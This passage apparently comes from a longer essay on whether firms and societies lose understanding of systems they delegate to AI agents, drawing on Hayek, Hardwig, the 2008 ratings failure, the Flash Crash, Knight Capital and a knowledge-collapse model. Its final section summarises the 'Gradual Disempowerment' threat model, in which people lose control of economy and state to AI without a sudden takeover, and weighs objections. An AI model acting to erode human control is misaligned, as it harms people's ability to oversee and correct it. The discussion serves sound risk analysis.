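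People can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's subject, argues that variation in how people work is an indispensable asset as well as a source of error. A clerk might ask why a supplier has changed its bank details, even if the payment is within every limit. A clerk who still deals with suppliers and knows how they normally behave is more likely to ask.

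It makes sense to let programs check dates, prices and limits, while people decide what they want and whether the programs still work. Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm is broken also applies to the checking programs. A company could test them by planting wrong bookings, but whoever writes the tests has to know what a wrong booking looks like.

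## Can firms and markets lose understanding of the systems they depend on?

Firms and markets lost understanding of systems they depended on several times before AI agents existed. Knowing little about the systems one uses is usually harmless. It becomes dangerous when nobody understands an important part, when mistakes stay hidden, or when there is nothing to switch to. AI agents could make such failures more common, but the best-known model of a general collapse in knowledge depends on a number that nobody has measured.

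### Why most ignorance is harmless

Suppose the price of tin rises because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that a manager who buys tin for cans doesn't need to know which. She only needs to know that tin has become scarcer, and she can see that from the price. If she switches to aluminium, its price rises a little too, and people who have never heard of the mine start using less aluminium.

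Hayek argued against central planning. He thought no planning board could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns temporary local details, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without having it themselves. He quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who said that civilisation advances by increasing the number of "operations which we can perform without thinking about them".

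But somebody still has to know about the mine. In Hayek's example, a few people learn of the shortage directly, and their response affects the price that everyone else sees. He also observed that goods continue to be delivered because another supplier takes over when one fails.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can reasonably believe an expert's conclusion, such as a doctor's diagnosis, without understanding the evidence, provided they have good reason to think that the expert understands it. He also argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, since an amateur's own diagnosis, for example, would usually be worse than the doctor's.

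Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was calculated. He suggested that the group might have known the result even though no member did. But a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence, because otherwise everyone in it is relying on a guess.

The two authors' examples suggest three conditions for safe dependence, though neither lists them. Someone must understand each part of the system, mistakes must be visible to people who can correct them, and users must be able to switch to another supplier.

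AI agents may meet these conditions less well than human experts do. In a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that society understands more than any of its members because people share a language and trust experts. He thinks AI agents disrupt this arrangement because they can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or reliably predict the agents.

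### Credit ratings, the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Before 2008, investors around the world bought securities backed by American mortgages because rating agencies had given them their top grade, triple-A. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011 that Moody's gave this grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

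An investor who trusted the rating was behaving like Hardwig's patient. The problem lay with those the investor relied on. Until late 2006, Moody's had no model designed for the particular risks of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and by then it had rated almost 19,000 subprime securities. Banks had better evidence from a firm called Clayton, which they had hired to check samples of the loans they were buying. Over 18 months, 28% of the loans it checked failed to meet the lenders' standards. The banks bought many of these loans anyway. The commission reviewed prospectuses for investors and found that they did not include Clayton's results.

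Rising house prices also hid the mistakes, since a borrower who couldn't pay could refinance or sell. Investors couldn't easily turn to another source, because the three large agencies used similar methods and regulations obliged some investors to use their ratings. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could switch to an agency that gave higher ones, so competition between agencies made the problem worse. Hardwig had noted that an expert's conflict of interest matters more to laypeople than to other experts, because laypeople cannot check the expert's argument. A user whose agent earns commissions from sellers is in a similar position.

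The Flash Crash shows that a market can fail even when each firm understands its own program. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their explanation on 30 September. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to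 50,000, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if there were no more real buyers.

The regulators took nearly five months to explain a crash that had lasted less than an hour, partly because they had to piece together records from many separate trading venues. They may still have missed one of its causes. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists still disagree about how much they contributed to the crash.

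The market recovered long before anyone could explain what had happened. A five-second halt in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. A market may therefore survive a fault that nobody fully understands, as long as the fault is obvious and somebody can stop trading. But a small error in thousands of agents' purchases would not trigger a halt.

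Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician installing new code on Knight's eight servers missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that used to switch it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that kept count, and nobody had tested it since. Knight's system made about four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

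Nobody at Knight understood the visible signs of the mistake. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

Of these cases, Knight's loss is the closest to what might happen to a company that delegates to AI agents for years. Knight's staff had forgotten how one part of their system worked, as Bainbridge feared operators would, so their repair made things worse. The failure was much less serious for everyone else, because customers could send their orders to other brokers and a competitor took Knight over the following year. If most brokers had been running the same faulty code, customers would have had few alternatives.

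### A model of knowledge collapse

In these failures, specific people lost or lacked specific knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask whether AI could erode what a whole society knows. Their working paper is purely theoretical.

To invest well in the model, a person needs both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds behave, and context-specific knowledge, such as when they will need the money. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. In the model, knowing one's own circumstances is worth nothing without some general knowledge.

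People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. Someone who works through a book on investing learns about bonds and about how much risk they can bear. They benefit from what they learn about themselves. What they learn about bonds also spreads a little, perhaps through conversations or answers on a website, and adds to what everyone knows. Each person's contribution is too small to affect them, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to study.

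The mathematics uses precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's error. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about their own circumstances. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both errors are within a fixed margin:

chance of success = G(X) × G(Y)

G is the chance that a normally distributed error of that precision falls within the margin. It is 68% when the precision is 1 and 95% when it is 4. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, knowledge of one's own circumstances is:

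Y = what the person already knows + b × effort + the AI's accuracy

Here b is how much each unit of effort teaches people about themselves. The AI's advice adds to the same total as the person's own effort. Because extra precision helps less when Y is already high, better advice makes studying less worthwhile. People choose the effort that maximises their chance of success minus the burden of effort, which is effort^α/α. Because α is above 1, each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before.

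General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

next X = 1/[1/(X + c × total effort) + d]

The number c is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and d is how much the world changes. New investments appear and old rules of thumb stop working, so a society that stops learning gradually knows less about the world. Total effort is higher when more people share what they learn.

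An example with these formulas shows how better AI can leave people worse off. The falls in general knowledge in the last two rows are illustrative assumptions.

| Situation | X | Y | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | 65% |
| Good AI | 4 | 4 | 91% |
| Better AI | 4 | 9 | 95% |
| Better AI, after general knowledge falls | 1 | 9 | 68% |
| Better AI, after it falls further | 0.25 | 9 | 38% |

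Good AI raises the chance of success by 26 percentage points, and better AI adds only another four. If the better AI also discourages enough study to reduce X from 4 to 1, the loss of 27 points far exceeds the four-point gain. People also save effort by studying less, but these savings shrink as study approaches zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on what people initially know, long-run welfare falls once the AI's accuracy passes a certain point.

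Whether knowledge declines or collapses depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, which here equals 1/(α − 1). With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for studying cuts effort by about a third.

An elasticity of 4 is also the dividing line in the model. Suppose general knowledge is already close to zero and then halves. The study effort needed to stop it falling further drops to a quarter of what it was, but people also study less because study has become less useful. If the elasticity is 2, they halve their effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling.

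When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is not too accurate, a society's general knowledge can therefore either settle at a high level or disappear, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Above a critical accuracy, the high stable level no longer exists, and general knowledge disappears wherever it started. As accuracy crosses that threshold, the level at which knowledge can settle drops abruptly from well above zero to zero.

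When the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap, but more accurate AI still lowers the stock of knowledge. If accuracy could increase without limit, knowledge and welfare would both approach zero here too.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might improve welfare by making the AI's advice less accurate. If knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt their knowledge, then allow advice up to the best level of accuracy. This would be hard to do safely. According to the formulas, when many people pool their knowledge and the elasticity is above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so overshooting it by a quarter could cause one.

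In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) think this remedy is politically unrealistic, since no developer wants to make its product worse and countries compete to have the best AI. They prefer helping people share and check what they know, which the model fully supports. Universities, professional bodies and open databases already do this. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, also mentions public forums and internet search.

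In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence those beliefs. They find that replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people learn less well about at least one subject.

### A simpler version

Kallel and El Louadi also offer a much simpler formula for how shared knowledge changes. It is their own sketch and leaves out much of the original model:

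next stock = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock + replenishment rate × effort

The stock stops changing when the knowledge people add equals the knowledge that goes out of date:

steady stock = (replenishment rate × effort)/depreciation rate

Suppose both rates are 0.1 a year. If effort is 0.8, the stock settles at 0.8. If AI leads people to cut their effort to 0.3, the stock eventually settles at 0.3. These figures are only an illustration, since Kallel and El Louadi give no numerical example.

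The stock of knowledge would fall slowly, to 0.75 after one year, about 0.60 after five and 0.47 after ten. Decisions might improve during the first few years, because the AI's advice helps immediately and most of the knowledge is still there. A study that compared workers' results before and after they got an AI assistant could correctly find a benefit but miss the later loss.

With effort fixed at 0.3, the formula gives a lower stock of knowledge but no collapse. The stock collapses only if effort falls along with it.

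### How well the model holds up

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. For comparison, most estimates of how much people change their working hours when their wages change are well below 1. Learning may be different, because someone who gets a good answer from an AI can stop studying a subject, whereas few people can stop working. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the elasticity must vary between occupations. Doctors and lawyers must train and stay up to date to hold a licence, but ordinary investors face no such requirement. This would make a collapse more plausible in personal finance than in medicine.

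The model also assumes at first that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, has given biologists knowledge that they all share. With the illustrative figures above, if human effort stayed at 0.3, AI would have to add 0.05 to the stock of general knowledge each year to restore it to 0.8. AI can also help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's quick fix into instructions that others can follow. If this made each unit of human effort add about 2.7 times as much to the stock, the stock would also return to 0.8.

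In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, if AI produces a steady supply of general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. If AI improves the pooling of human knowledge, the stock still falls to zero when advice is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. Their main argument therefore survives, but the theory can't determine whether the stock ends up near zero or only slightly lower than before, and that difference matters a great deal.

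Everyone in the model is alike, but Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real societies include older experts whose main work is passing on what they know. She compares them to grandmothers in hunter-gatherer societies, who provided for the young after their own childbearing years. These experts teach because they care about the people who depend on them or about their own reputation, so good AI advice doesn't remove their reason to teach. If even a few people keep adding to general knowledge this way, it cannot fall to zero.

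This is a good objection to the claim that knowledge would disappear completely, though the stock of knowledge could still settle at a very low level. Robbins's experts also have to be trained. Someone who will advise on pensions in 2060 is a beginner today, and may learn less if an AI does a beginner's work. Robbins herself cites research by Enrique Ide on how automating junior jobs can stop experienced workers passing on their skills. Older experts could therefore delay a collapse for a generation without preventing it, unless firms and universities keep training their successors.

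The best evidence that AI reduces public learning comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, including Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to it. The quality of the remaining posts did not change much, which suggests that the decline was not limited to easy or repeated questions.

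Programmers may still be solving the same problems and learning just as much, but in private chats and company documents. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the Stack Overflow figures cannot distinguish this from a real fall in learning. The difference matters less because an answer in a private chat doesn't help other programmers, though it might later if an AI company trains a model on the chat or the programmer publishes the finished code. The figures also don't measure how strongly effort would respond as knowledge declined, so they cannot show whether a collapse is possible.

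The model fits an AI adviser better than an agent that makes the decisions itself. In the model, the AI tells people about their own circumstances, and they combine this with general knowledge to decide. An agent that managed a person's investments could supply the general knowledge too, and its user might do well without any. But the agent would have learned much of what it knows from people who worked it out themselves, and that knowledge would go out of date unless somebody kept learning.

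Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI depends on human learning, but their equations keep the AI's accuracy fixed however much general knowledge disappears. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, accuracy depends on that knowledge, so AI advice should eventually get worse in the fields where people have stopped learning. They consider this the most distinctive prediction. Advice that never got worse would be evidence against their version but not against the original equations.

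Kallel and El Louadi also note that Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful, and that later critics had similar fears about printing and the internet. Those inventions mostly helped people store and share knowledge, but AI can replace the reasoning itself, so the earlier false alarms give only modest reason for optimism.

### When agents do the bidding

Even if people keep learning, prices may reflect less of what they know when agents trade for them. In a 2026 paper, the economist Lynne Kiesling, the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin argue that AI agents move Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge into the relationship between the agent and its principal rather than solving it. Kiesling discusses the paper on her blog, Knowledge Problem.

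Kiesling's example is a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating as prices change. In a system she and Chassin worked on, thermostats, batteries and cars bid in a local market according to their owners' settings, and the resulting price determines how much power each device uses. Nobody has to know why electricity is expensive on a given evening, just as Hayek's manager doesn't need to know about the mine.

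But the agent can base its bids only on information it has been given or can work out. Suppose a parent has to leave for a flight at four in the morning, but the agent plans to have the car ready by seven. It will wait for cheaper electricity at five. The parent has the kind of passing local knowledge that Hayek thought only the person on the spot could use, and neither the agent's bid nor the market price reflects it. Kiesling also warns that the family may understand less about why the agent acted, even as the family's bills fall.

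This is a smaller problem than the collapse of general knowledge, and a household can correct it by telling the agent about the flight. It becomes more serious when many people leave out the same information. If every agent assumes that its user needs the car at seven, they may all charge the cars at five and strain the local grid.

Kiesling reports a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which welfare fell by 88% when everyone used agents, because the agents overcrowded the market. Adding a price mechanism, which the agents had not developed on their own, recovered most of the loss. The percentage depends on how the researchers designed the simulated market, but the result fits Hayek's view that traders need prices to coordinate, and suggests that this also applies to machines. The simulation doesn't show that the prices would reflect what the agents' users wanted.

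### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by AI, and even if most AI systems do what their owners ask.

One argument starts from the fact that firms have always needed workers and customers, and governments have always needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence beyond their formal rights, since workers can strike and officials can refuse an order. If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms and governments will have less reason to care what people want. A firm that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose business to one that doesn't, so competition could weaken people's influence even if nobody intends it.

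Losses in one area could then make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that collect most of their revenue from such companies would need voters' goodwill less. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these losses could eventually become irreversible and leave people unable to meet even their basic needs.

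In this argument, people mainly lose power, which is different from losing understanding. A citizen could understand why her wages had fallen and still be unable to do anything about it. But less understanding would make the loss of power harder to notice. A family that cannot tell whether its agent serves the family or the provider has little reason to complain.

Critics reply that people would still have property, shares and votes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments give them close attention. People with loyal AI agents could also ask them to explain what was happening and how to protect themselves. This would remove much of the danger if the agents were truly loyal and nearly everyone had a good one.

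Kulveit and colleagues can answer that legal rights depend on somebody enforcing them. Pensioners vote in a system that still needs human workers and officials, and many have working children who would object if pensions stopped. Some governments funded mainly by oil do respond less to their citizens, although Norway shows that a country with strong institutions can avoid this.

The argument is plausible, but it concerns an economy in which AI has replaced most human work, and it includes no estimate of how likely that is or how long it would take. Today's shopping agents are weak evidence for it because people still buy little through them.
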